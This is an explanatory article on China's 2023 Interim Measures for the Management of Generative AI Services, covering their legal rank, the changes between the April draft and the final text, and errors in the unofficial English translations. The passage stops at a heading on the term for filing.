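# China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI and their English translations

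## What the 2023 rules are and who translates them

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services ("the Measures") are Chinese regulations on AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video and similar content for the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted the Measures and issued them jointly with six other government agencies in July 2023. Zeng, a University of Hong Kong research fellow who co-wrote a commentary on the Measures for the Future of Privacy Forum, calls the 24 articles China's first binding regulation on generative AI.

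Readers who don't know Chinese depend on English translations of the Measures, none of which is official. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translates many Chinese policy documents but does not appear to have translated the Measures. It has translated the technical standards that spell out the Measures in detail, and it refers readers to a website called China Law Translate for the Measures themselves.

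### Dates

The CAC published a draft of 21 articles on 11 April 2023 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, stopped taking comments on 10 May. The preamble to the Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), shows that the CAC's leadership adopted the Measures at a meeting on 23 May, less than two weeks after the consultation ended. The other six agencies then consented, but the preamble does not give the dates, so it is unclear how much the wording changed after that meeting.

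The joint order, No. 15, is dated 10 July. The CAC published it on its website on the afternoon of 13 July, and the Measures took effect on 15 August. Some accounts give the date of issue as 10 July, the date on the order, and others give it as 13 July, the date of publication.

The six agencies besides the CAC are the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the Ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security, and the broadcasting regulator.

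### Whom the Measures bind

The duties fall mainly on providers, meaning organisations or individuals that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Under Article 22, this includes a company that offers its model through a programming interface (API) so that other firms can build products on it. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. On that wording, the Measures do not cover a bank that runs a model only for its own staff or a laboratory that has not released its model. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang likewise describe the Measures as aimed at the risks of public-facing services, especially those related to the content of information.

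The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those provided from abroad. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to have the relevant bodies take "technical measures" against it, which can mean blocking. "Mainland" here translates 境内, literally "inside the borders". In a note to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), CSET's translators explain that the term excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A chatbot open only to people in Hong Kong is therefore not a service to the public under Article 2.

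The content rules in Article 4 apply to using a service as well as providing one, but nearly all the other duties fall on providers. Under Article 17, a provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly the power to shape what people think or to get them to act together.

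### Legal rank

The Measures are departmental rules (部门规章), binding rules that ministries and agencies under the State Council, China's central government, can make on their own authority. The State Council's administrative regulations rank above them, and laws, which only the National People's Congress and its standing committee can pass, rank above both.

Jidong Lin described part of this ranking in China Justice Observer's *China to Regulate Generative AI* (2023), while the text was still a draft. Lin wrote that the CAC can't make laws and that nothing it issues may conflict with one. Lin also saw an advantage in the low rank, because an agency can write or amend a rule with less formality than a law needs and so can respond quickly to a new technology. The final text came out 93 days after the draft, which supports Lin's point about speed.

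Lin left open whether the CAC would produce a rule or a "normative document", a looser kind of official paper with less legal force. The final Measures are a departmental rule, since they have both the decision at a meeting of the agency's leadership and the signed order from its head that such a rule needs.

The measures' rank also limits the penalties. Under Article 21, officials first apply the punishments in existing laws and administrative regulations. If none is suitable, the agencies can warn a provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

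A rule of this rank also needs a basis in higher law. The CAC named three laws in the April draft: the Cybersecurity Law, which governs the running of networks; the Data Security Law, which governs the handling of data; and the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main privacy statute. Article 1 of the final text keeps all three and adds the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which promotes research. Officials named the same four laws in a Q&A about the Measures, available in Chinese as the Fushun municipal government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, and described the Measures as carrying out provisions in each of them.

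### Two earlier rules

Some of the mechanisms in the Measures come from older CAC rules, so the 24 articles refer to procedures set out elsewhere.

Algorithm filing (备案) is one of these. It comes from the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services, in force since March 2022, which govern the algorithms that apps and websites use to choose and rank what each person sees. The provider submits details of its algorithm to the CAC, which adds the algorithm to a list. Article 17 of the Measures refers providers to the 2022 Provisions for filing, and for changing or cancelling a filing, instead of setting its own procedure. The 2022 Provisions are not an obvious fit for chatbots, because a recommendation algorithm sorts existing items while a chatbot writes new ones.

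The duty to label generated images and video comes from the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services, which Article 12 refers to. The CAC issued these provisions with the industry and public security ministries, and they have applied since January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for computer-generated or altered media, such as swapped faces and cloned voices. The term also covers generated text, so a chatbot can fall under both the provisions and the interim measures.

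Hogan Lovells' *China's proposals to regulate generative AI* describes the deep synthesis provisions as the CAC's first measures concerning AI. That count seems too narrow, because the CAC had already regulated recommendation algorithms, which most engineers would consider AI.

The firm's count leaves out the 2022 rule, although recommendation algorithms usually rely on machine learning too. Chinese regulators now treat the three sets of rules as a group. Article 1 of their 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content cites all three alongside the Cybersecurity Law, as AGORA's English text, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, shows.

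The security assessment in Article 17 comes from a separate, older CAC rule on online services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization. The CAC cited that rule by name in the April draft.

### Why no English version is official

The seven agencies issued the Measures in Chinese. Under China's Legislation Law, the standard text of a departmental rule is the one printed in an official gazette, and the Measures appeared in the State Council's gazette. Officials and courts apply that text. An English version is a translator's interpretation of it, and a provider that relied on a mistranslation would still be bound by the Chinese text.

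Some English copies look more official than they are. The law firm Sidley hosts a printout of a web page from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). The regulator's web address is at the top, but the list of agencies is followed by a stray "make" where the Chinese has 令, "order". This looks like a machine translation error. The same "make" appears in the copy on the policy website Digital Watch, the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, though the site labels its copy unofficial and links to the Chinese.

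### The translators

Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, founded China Law Translate. The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025) describes the site's translations as open-source. According to ChinaFile, the site crowd-sources its unofficial English versions and keeps the original Chinese text with them, so readers can compare the two.

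DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, has published translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy since 2017. It published an English version of the April draft, with the Chinese text below it.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, studies China's armed forces and aerospace sector. It also publishes English translations of Chinese documents, including the Measures.

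Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* notes that CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. CSET commissions translations of Chinese policy papers, plans and standards, and an in-house translation manager edits them.

### What CSET did and did not translate

CSET probably has no translation of the Measures. The best evidence is in its translation of a national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which it finished in May 2026. The translator's notes link to CSET's own translations of the standard's earlier versions, but the note on the Measures, in the list of references, links to China Law Translate.

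Other evidence is weaker. The Measures are not on a list of notable translations that CSET (2025) published that December, but the list covers standards, and the Measures are not a standard. CSET does translate some regulations, and its catalogue, CSET's *Reports*, includes a draft Chinese regulation on AI ethics reviews. There may still be an overlooked translation. A search for one would need to cover two versions of the title, because CSET's translators wrote "Interim Measures for the Administration of" in 2023 and 2024 and "for the Management of" in 2026.

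CSET's translations of the related standards are these:

| Document | Date of Chinese text | Date of CSET translation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safety requirements, TC260 draft | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 |
| Basic safety requirements, TC260 final version | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 |
| Basic safety requirements, draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Data annotation (labelling), draft national standard | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 |
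| Training data, draft national standard | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 |
| Basic safety requirements, final national standard | 25 April 2025 | 28 May 2026 |

The earliest of these documents, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), states that its requirements support the Measures. CSET translated that draft into English within a month. The later texts took longer, partly because China did not post the final national standard online until 30 June 2025, two months after issuing it.

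CSET also has a link to an English version of the rules through Helen Toner, whom it has listed as its director of strategy. She translated the April draft for Stanford with Seaton Huang, Zac Haluza and Rogier Creemers, and DigiChina published the translation as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). According to the credit line, the team consulted China Law Translate's version during editing, so agreement between the two English drafts is not fully independent evidence of what the Chinese means.

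The other tie is AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and standards. According to ETO's *AGORA*, the archive belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, and CSET's data and analysis teams maintain it. AGORA's entry for the Measures, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), includes a complete English text, which it credits to China Law Translate and marks as unofficial. The entry needs some care because it dates the proposal of the Measures to 10 July 2024, a year after their enactment, and an editor has not yet reviewed its machine-generated summary.

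## April to July 2023: from the draft to the final text

When the CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, the deep synthesis provisions had been in force for only three months and already covered chatbots. In The China Project's *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, Daum found little difference between the definitions in the two documents and called such a quick update surprising. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, also compared the definitions, in DigiChina's specialist forum *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future*. He found that the CAC had reworded the description of the technology and replaced "virtual scenes" with "code" in the list of outputs, but had changed little else.

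Sheehan's explanation was that officials had written the earlier deep synthesis provisions with images and audio in mind. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) later showed in detail that the provisions grew out of alarm over face-swap videos. They mentioned text, but nobody drafting them expected tens of millions of people to be talking to chatbots, and then OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schaefer, a technology specialist at the consultancy Trivium, thought the provisions clearly covered ChatGPT but did not address a new concern, the data used to train such models. Daum called the draft a "band aid", a quick response to one emerging problem.

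Two English translations of the draft appeared before the end of April, one by Daum on China Law Translate and one by Huang and colleagues on DigiChina. All four of the DigiChina translators also wrote for DigiChina's forum, so some of the best-known criticism of the draft came from people who had just translated it.

The CAC renumbered many of the provisions in the final text:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
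|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2 | Art. 2 |
| Banned content and accuracy | Art. 4 | Art. 4 |
| Responsibility as producer | Art. 5 | Arts. 9, 22 |
| Security assessment and filing | Art. 6 | Art. 17 |
| Training data | Art. 7 | Art. 7 |
| Annotation | Art. 8 | Art. 8 |
| Users' real names | Art. 9 | none |
| Users' data | Art. 11 | Art. 11 |
| Dealing with unlawful output | Arts. 13, 15 | Art. 14 |
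| Disclosure | Art. 17 | Art. 19 |
| Services from abroad | none | Art. 20 |
| Penalties | Art. 20 | Art. 21 |

Commentaries sometimes cite the wrong article number. For example, *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023) places the draft's three-month limit for retraining in Article 13, but it is in Article 15.

### What a model may produce

Draft Article 4 required generated content to be "true and accurate". Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected in its forum that models learn patterns from text without understanding whether it is true. Chen also found the standard vague, because the CAC had not defined truth and an incomplete answer can mislead as badly as a false one. Sheehan added that the requirement made sense for language models but not for images.

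The final Article 4 instead requires providers to take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. A provider whose chatbot invented a court case would have breached the draft. Under the final text, a breach depends on whether the provider had done enough to prevent such errors. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng's comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes this as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) describes a shift from strict liability towards a negligence standard.

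That is right about accuracy but not about political content. Article 4 of the Chinese text from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) still forbids services from generating (不得生成) content that incites subversion or separatism, and it doesn't mention "effective measures". The CAC also expanded the list to include content that endangers national security or harms the country's image. It narrowed the ban in other respects by dropping content that "may upset economic order or social order", changing "false information" to information that is "false and harmful", and tying the whole list to what existing laws and regulations prohibit.

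Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, explained in the DigiChina forum why this ban is hard to obey. Censors can block a search term, but keyword filters don't work on a model that writes a new answer each time. Triolo expected the CAC to push companies towards "political alignment", meaning they would have to train their models to avoid forbidden answers. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, similarly reads the final rules as leaving industry some room but still requiring companies to find a technical solution.

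### Who answers for the output

Draft Article 5 held a provider responsible as the producer of whatever its product generated, even if the provider only offered its model to other firms through an API. In the DigiChina forum, Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, called this "appealingly simple" compared with the European Union's months of debate on the same question. But she thought it would cause practical problems, because the developer would be liable even for problems caused by a client's app design. She wondered whether the clause would survive the consultation.

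The final text largely keeps the draft's approach to responsibility. Article 9 retains the responsibility and Article 22 still counts API companies as providers, but the legal label changed. Sun and Zeng point out that the draft's "producer of generated content" was a new and undefined term, whereas the final text uses "producer of online information content", which comes from a 2019 CAC rule. They doubt that this term fits, because the producers in the 2019 rule create or publish content themselves, but a chatbot writes in response to its user's prompts.

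The final Article 9 also requires a service agreement between the provider and its registered users. They can use the agreement to divide some duties, though Sun and Zeng argue that a provider can't use it to avoid all liability. This doesn't settle Toner's question about developers and their clients. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, concludes that a developer and its client could both count as providers of the same service.

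### Retraining within three months

If a model produced content that broke the rules, draft Article 15 gave the provider three months to prevent a repetition by retraining the model or by similar means. Filtering alone was not enough. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) explains that companies would have had to retrain outside their normal development cycles and keep correcting old models, which would have been especially hard for open-source developers. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, noted that open-source models often pass through many hands and that their makers often don't fully disclose the training data, so a business building on one might be unable to retrain it or even assess it.

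The final text drops the deadline. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the problem by "measures such as model optimization training". Retraining is now one of several possible remedies. But the provider must also report the content to the authorities, which the draft did not require.

Article 14 contains the duty to stop generating illegal content, which Duan and colleagues wrongly count among the deletions. Li Aijun, a commentator in the Chinese outlet Huanqiu, compared Article 14 to a "safe harbour", a rule that shields companies from liability if they follow set steps. Officials may apply it that way, but the article contains no promise of immunity.

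Providers' duty to act against users also changed. Draft Article 19 required providers to suspend or cut off users who broke the law or violated "business ethics or social virtue", for instance by posting spam. The final text covers only illegal activity and allows providers to start with a warning or a limit on functions. But it also requires them to keep records and report the user, which the draft did not.

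### Security assessment

Draft Article 6 required providers of any generative AI service offered to the public to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file their algorithms before launch. Sun and Zeng reported in June that seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the assessment to services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization. Article 17 of the final text adopts that limit and applies it to filing as well.

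The CAC also removed the word "before" from the assessment requirement. Jia and Wang (2023) noted this in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* on the day of publication. Under Article 17, providers must follow "relevant state provisions" for the assessment, so the timing now depends on those rules. Zhang still describes the requirement as a licence that a company needs before launch.

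How much the change helps companies depends on how many services meet the legal test, which Inside Privacy notes the Measures don't define. Still, the change can only have reduced the number of services covered. In their comparison, Sun and Zeng wrongly treat assessment and filing as an "added" requirement that offsets lighter penalties. The draft had already required both from more services.

### Training data

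The draft's data rules drew the strongest objections. Under Article 7, training data could not contain "content infringing intellectual property rights", and providers had to be able to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".

Schaefer told The China Project that nobody could meet the second requirement with data from the open internet, which is full of inaccurate and biased material. She expected companies to retreat, at least for a while, to narrow business uses. A carmaker, for instance, could train a model on customer records that it owned and could vouch for. Daum called the standard unworkable and gave the example of an image of an old unicorn painting. The image is false because unicorns don't exist, but it can still be an accurate copy of the painting. Daum also thought the copyright clause was circular, because it banned infringing data when it was still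 an open question whether training on a copyrighted work infringes copyright.

In the DigiChina forum, Toner saw one possible benefit, that Chinese teams might develop better tools for filtering data. But she thought they would more likely "struggle to assemble the enormous datasets" needed to keep up with foreign competitors.

The final Article 7 requires providers to take "effective measures" to improve the data and make it more accurate, objective and diverse, rather than to "ensure" its quality. The copyright clause now forbids infringing rights that others lawfully hold, which leaves Daum's question open. Zhang thinks this wording leaves the details to later court decisions or legislation. A new requirement is that the "foundational models" on which a provider builds must come from lawful sources, as must the data. Article 6 offers some help by promoting public platforms for training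 data and the opening of government data. The China Project links the emphasis on shared data to the scarcity of Chinese-language material online.

The clause that most worried Toner therefore never took effect, so her prediction is hard to test. Detailed data requirements returned later in technical standards. According to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the 2025 national standard calls for procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. A related draft standard treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of data safety, according to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

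CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in Chinese AI. An industry short of data would hardly fit that description, but this is only indirect evidence, and developers may have coped by ignoring the rules as much as by meeting them.

### Annotation and disclosure

The CAC tightened the rules on annotation. Draft Article 8 covered annotation by people (人工标注) and required clear rules, training for annotators and spot checks. The final article covers data annotation (数据标注), which seems to include labels produced by software. It also requires providers to assess annotation quality, supervise their annotators and teach them to respect the law.

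The final text narrowed the duty to disclose information. Draft Article 17 required providers to supply information that could affect users' "trust or choices", such as descriptions of the training data, the annotation rules and the underlying algorithms. The draft didn't make clear who would receive this information. Caroline Meinhardt, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thought that providers would have to share it with users, but the article also made the duty depend on what regulators asked for. In the final text, the detailed duty applies only when officials inspect a service, and Article 4 gives users a general commitment to greater transparency.

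The new Article 19 requires providers to explain (予以说明) the source, scale and type of their training data, their annotation rules and how their algorithms work. It separately requires them to provide "necessary" technical, data and other support. Sun and Zeng call the article stricter in one respect, because they read it as explicitly requiring providers to hand over "the actual training data and algorithms". The Chinese text doesn't explicitly require this. An inspector could perhaps use the phrase about support to demand the data itself, so their worry is reasonable, but it depends on how the phrase is interpreted. Inside Privacy reads the article as a duty to explain and assist. The article also requires inspectors to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, which the draft did not.

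### Research, internal use and services from abroad

Article 2 of the draft puzzled Toner. In DigiChina's English translation, the rules applied to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and also to services for the public, yet the later articles dealt only with providers. The translation seems to have caused the confusion. Sun and Zeng called a widely circulated version with this wording misleading, because in the Chinese the rules apply only when a service is provided to the public. The Chinese sentence has no "and" at that point, which supports their reading.

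The CAC removed doubt about whether the measures cover research and internal use by expressly exempting both in the final text. The words "to the public" were already in the draft, although The China Project describes them as an important addition. Inside Privacy warns that the exemption's limits could still be unclear if officials interpret "the public" broadly.

Article 20, on services from abroad, is also new, but the rules' reach over foreign providers is not. Sun and Zeng base that reach on Article 2 and present it as a change, although in June they had interpreted the draft the same way. Article 20 adds a means of blocking a service. Sun and Zeng connect the change to the trade in foreign accounts. Sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, had offered ChatGPT logins soon after its release. Inside Privacy notes that the Measures do not expressly forbid people in China to use a foreign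 service, but Duan and colleagues warn that officials could directly punish a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own public product.

### Users

Draft Article 9 would have made providers check users' real identities. The CAC dropped the clause, but it had only applied a requirement from the Cybersecurity Law, which remains in force, and Duan and colleagues caution that other rules may still make identity checks necessary. Jia and Wang's conclusion that people could now "technically" use the services anonymously therefore seems too hopeful. Duan and colleagues suggest that the CAC dropped the clause because these services are closer to private chat than to publishing, and because a company that offers only an API may be unable to check who the final users are.

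The CAC also dropped a ban on profiling users from what they type. This gives providers more freedom to learn from conversations, though they still may not collect unnecessary personal information, and the Personal Information Protection Law still applies. The duty to prevent overreliance and addiction, which covered all users in the draft, now covers only minors. The CAC added health to the list of forbidden grounds for discrimination and, in the Chinese text, removed race (种族) but kept ethnicity (民族).

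### Penalties

Under the draft, a provider that refused to correct a violation or committed a serious one faced suspension or termination of its service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000 at the time). The final Article 21 keeps only suspension. Sun and Zeng therefore write that the Measures "relax penalties".

This is true only of the fallback penalties, which apply to violations that no other law punishes. Both the draft and the final text put the punishments in existing laws first, and the fines in those laws can be far larger than the one that the CAC removed. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan, or 5 per cent of a company's annual turnover, in serious cases. A provider that misuses personal data therefore risks as much under the final text as it would have under the draft.

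### Who shaped the revision

Schaefer had predicted that companies would tell the CAC "you guys are going to kill us on this", and that comparing the draft with the final text would show what they had complained about. The changes suggest that Schaefer was right. The final text replaced duties that critics had called impossible, such as guaranteeing true output and accurate data, with duties to make an effort, and it dropped the deadline for retraining.

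Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to feedback from legal experts and industry, including Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other AI companies, as well as research institutes linked to the industry ministry. But they rely on public statements and say only that this input "appears" to have played a role. Sheehan found that technology companies had influenced the earlier rule, persuading regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes".

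Zhang puts more weight on bargaining within the government. She sees the final text as a compromise in which the agencies that wanted to develop AI had more influence than those that wanted strict control. China's economy was weak in 2023, and the country's leaders wanted to restore business confidence after a long crackdown on technology companies. The three articles that promote innovation (3, 5 and 6) fit this account, since all but a few of their lines are new.

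The China Project cites the order of the signatures as further support, since the economic planning agency and the science ministry are listed before the industry and public security ministries. This is weak evidence, because the State Council normally lists its ministries in that order.

The two explanations are compatible and would lead to much the same edits. A Q&A from the Cyberspace Administration of China mentions neither. It begins with an instruction from Xi Jinping to value the development of general AI, foster innovation and guard against risks.

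The CAC also added the word "interim" (暂行) to the title. Zhang thinks this weakens the signal to investors, because a government that calls its rules temporary commits itself less firmly to keeping them lenient.

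## July 2023 onward: the English versions of the final text

China Law Translate posted an English version of the Measures on 13 July 2023, the day the CAC published them. A copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Generative AI Interim Measures* links to a chart comparing the draft with the final text and to an overview of the main changes. China Law Translate's version is probably the one most English readers have seen, because AGORA copied it, Sun and Zeng quoted it and CSET's translators link to it.

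At least seven other versions or copies exist. Larry Catá Backer, a law professor, posted what he called a "crude English translation" on 14 July, with a commentary comparing the Measures to a US investigation of OpenAI. LexisNexis China, a legal database, had a version by 19 July, when the Library of Congress's *China* (2023) quoted its Article 9. Mok's *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is a version for subscribers to China Law & Practice. Josh Baughman's version for the China Aerospace Studies Institute followed on 7 August. The institute's introduction, on Air University's website, says the Measures represent "a significant strategic goal", so the institute is more interested in Chinese strategy than in compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *China* is an undated translation, and Sidley and Digital Watch have copies by unnamed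 translators.

| Version | Date | Use and access |
|---|---|---|
| China Law Translate | 13 July 2023 | General reference, free |
| Backer | 14 July 2023 | Background to a blog commentary, free |
| LexisNexis China | By 19 July 2023 | Legal practice, mostly for subscribers |
| Mok | 4 August 2023 | Legal practice, subscribers only |
| China Aerospace Studies Institute | 7 August 2023 | Research on Chinese strategy |
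| Digital Policy Alert | Undated | Policy tracking, free |
| Sidley's copy | Printed 14 April 2024 | A law firm's copy of the CAC page, free |
| Digital Watch's copy | Undated | Policy reference, free |

DigiChina appears to have translated only the draft. An archive at the Australian National University holds DigiChina's translation of the draft, but its English copy of the final text, collected on 28 July 2023, comes from China Law Translate. This is weak evidence about what DigiChina did after that date, but no DigiChina translation of the final text has been found.

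### The title and the order number

The English versions differ even in the title. 暂行 means "for the time being", and 管理 can be "management" or "administration". China Law Translate, LexisNexis China and Digital Policy Alert use "Interim Measures for the Management of". Mok uses "Tentative Measures for the Administration of", and *Comparative analysis of the 'Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cai and Zhu, 2023) uses "Interim Administrative Provisions". Digital Watch uses "Administration" in its heading and "Management" in the order below it.

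These wording choices don't change any duty, though "Tentative" makes binding rules sound like a proposal. "Provisions" could lead a reader to the wrong document because it is the usual English for 规定, the word in the titles of the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. China Law Translate makes the same mistake in Article 1, which begins "These Provisions".

The CAC also appears under several names. Sidley's copy has "State Internet Information Office" at the top and "Cyberspace Administration of China" a few lines later. China Law Translate has "state internet information department" in Article 20.

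The stray "make" before "No. 15" in the Sidley and Digital Watch copies is probably a machine translation error. 令 here means "order", but it can also be a verb meaning "make" or "cause", and translation software can easily confuse the two when the character stands alone on a line. LexisNexis China has "Order No.15". Backer's text also has "make" and, like Sidley's copy, ends Article 10 with a stranded "Serve", which should be the last word of "generative artificial intelligence services". Sidley's Article 21 is worded so that laws and regulations are punished instead of providers. The printout carries the address of the CAC's Chinese page, so it may be a browser's automatic translation.

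### Where the wording goes wrong

The copies that look machine-made are clumsy, but at several points they are more accurate than China Law Translate's text. The table compares four versions, using AGORA's copy of the China Law Translate text.

| Chinese and literal sense | AGORA | Digital Policy Alert | Sidley | Digital Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 不得生成, must not generate (Art. 4) | no verb | "shall not include" | "shall not incite" | "do not generate" |
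| 国家政权, state power (Art. 4) | "national sovereignty" | "power of the State" | "state power" | "state power" |
| 民族, ethnicity (Art. 4) | "race, ethnicity" | "race, ethnicity" | "ethnicity" | "ethnicity" |
| 算力, computing power (Art. 6) | "algorithm" | "computing power" | "computing" | "computing" |
| 数据标注, data annotation (Art. 8) | "manual tagging" | "data annotation" | "data annotation" | "data labeling" |
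| 保护, protection (Art. 11) | "confidentiality" | "protect" | "protect" | "protect" |
| 规模, scale (Art. 19) | "models" | "scale" | "scale" | "scale" |

In AGORA's Article 4(1), a list of unlawful content follows "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" without a verb forbidding it. Most readers will guess that the content is banned, but they can't tell whether the ban is on generating it, publishing it or asking for it. The Chinese text bans generating it. AGORA reformats the texts it copies, so the verb may have been lost there rather than at China Law Translate. Sidley's copy has the wrong verb. Under its wording, providers and users must not "incite subversion", whereas the Chinese text forbids generating content that does so.

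"National sovereignty" in the same clause mistranslates 国家政权, which means the power of those who govern the state. Sovereignty, 主权, is a state's independence from other states. Inciting subversion of state power is a crime in China, and prosecutors have used the charge against critics of Communist Party rule. The translation keeps the duty to block unlawful content, but a reader would misunderstand one of the most important categories of that content and might think of territorial disputes instead of political dissent. LexisNexis China also has "national sovereignty", in a phrase almost identical to China Law Translate's. One translator may have drawn on the other, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent support.

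The error in Article 19, "models" for 规模 (scale), changes what a provider must explain. Under the Chinese text, inspectors can require a provider to explain how much training data it used, but the mistranslation omits this. "Models" adds little to the duty, because the provider must explain its algorithms anyway. 规模 shares a character with 模型 (model), which may explain the error. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) quotes the article with "source, scale and type". Sun and Zeng also have "scale" here, although they use China Law Translate's English for other articles.

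The English translation misled them on Article 6, where they quote "sharing of algorithm resources" and conclude that the Measures promote infrastructure "for sharing data resources and algorithms". The Chinese text is about sharing computing power, the capacity to train and run models. Article 6 states a policy and puts no duty on providers, but a company that relied on the English might think the government wanted it to share its algorithms with competitors.

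The word "confidentiality" in Article 11 is too narrow. A provider could keep users' conversations secret and still fail to protect them, for instance by losing the data. The Personal Information Protection Law would fill much of this gap.

#### Traces of the draft

Several of the errors look like remnants of the draft. The CAC removed "race" from the list of forbidden grounds for discrimination, yet China Law Translate, Digital Policy Alert and LexisNexis China all keep it. The machine translations correctly omit it, presumably because the software had no earlier translation to revise. LexisNexis China also omits the duty to keep trade secrets in Article 4(3), which the CAC added in July. Digital Policy Alert retains "products and services" in Article 4, where the final text mentions only services. China Law Translate's "manual tagging" matches Article 8 of the draft but not Article 8 of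 the final text. A Chinese-language table by the law firm Zhong Lun shows the draft and final articles side by side.

This misleads anyone who compares DigiChina's translation of the draft with AGORA's copy of the final text. The CAC seems to have replaced "state power" with "national sovereignty" and "scale" with "models", but the Chinese words are the same in the draft and the final text. The comparison also hides two real changes, the removal of race and the wider scope of the annotation rules.

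In LexisNexis China's translation, Article 4(1) bans "false or harmful information". The Chinese, 虚假有害信息, has no conjunction between the two adjectives, and "false and harmful" is the more natural reading. "Or" would extend the ban to harmless mistakes and to true statements that officials consider harmful, which would undo part of the narrowing between April and July.

#### Missing paragraphs

Digital Policy Alert's version is accurate on most of the terms in the table, but it lacks the second paragraphs of Articles 11 and 14. The missing part of Article 11 requires providers to handle people's requests to see, copy, correct or delete their personal information. The missing part of Article 14 requires providers to report users who break the law with their services, for example by writing scam messages with a chatbot.

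The same version omits the words that tie the list in Article 4(1) to content "prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so the ban looks wider than it is. It also combines the removal of illegal content and the retraining of the model in Article 14, so that "promptly" applies to both. In the Chinese, "promptly" applies to stopping and removing the content.

#### Summaries and dates

Summaries of the Measures also contain errors, some of which come from the draft. Longterm Wiki lists real-name verification of users as a requirement, although the CAC dropped that clause. AGORA's machine-generated summary states that providers must "ensure content accuracy", but Article 4 requires only effective measures to improve it. The Library of Congress describes Article 17 as requiring certain providers to apply to the CAC for a security assessment. That matches the draft, but the final article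 requires them to "carry out" (开展) an assessment and does not name the CAC.

AGORA mistakenly dates the proposal a year after enactment. The error doesn't affect the text, but it would distort a calculation of how long Chinese rules take to pass. AGORA's separate entry for the draft has the correct date.

### Terms with no single English equivalent

#### 安全: safety or security

English speakers often use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attackers. Chinese has one word for both, so translators have to choose each time. China Law Translate has "development and security" in Article 3 and "safe, stable" services in Article 13. Digital Policy Alert has "safety" in Article 3 and "secure" in Article 13.

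CSET faced the same problem with the standard that elaborates on the Measures. China's TC260 gave it the English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), but CSET's translators changed "security" to "safety". They explain in a note that the document is mainly about preventing "accidents or unforeseen problems" and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage.

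That reasoning works well for biased answers or leaked personal details, but less well for political content, which the standard also covers. A chatbot that criticises China's political system may be working as its developers intended, without anyone having sabotaged it. "Safety" may also lead readers to expect a document about what Western researchers call safety risks, when much of the standard is about censorship.

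The Chinese term 安全评估 appears as "security assessment" in English versions of Article 17 and as "safety assessment" in CSET's translation. The choice of word doesn't alter any duty, but it can lead readers to think these are two different procedures.

#### 备案: filing, registration or record

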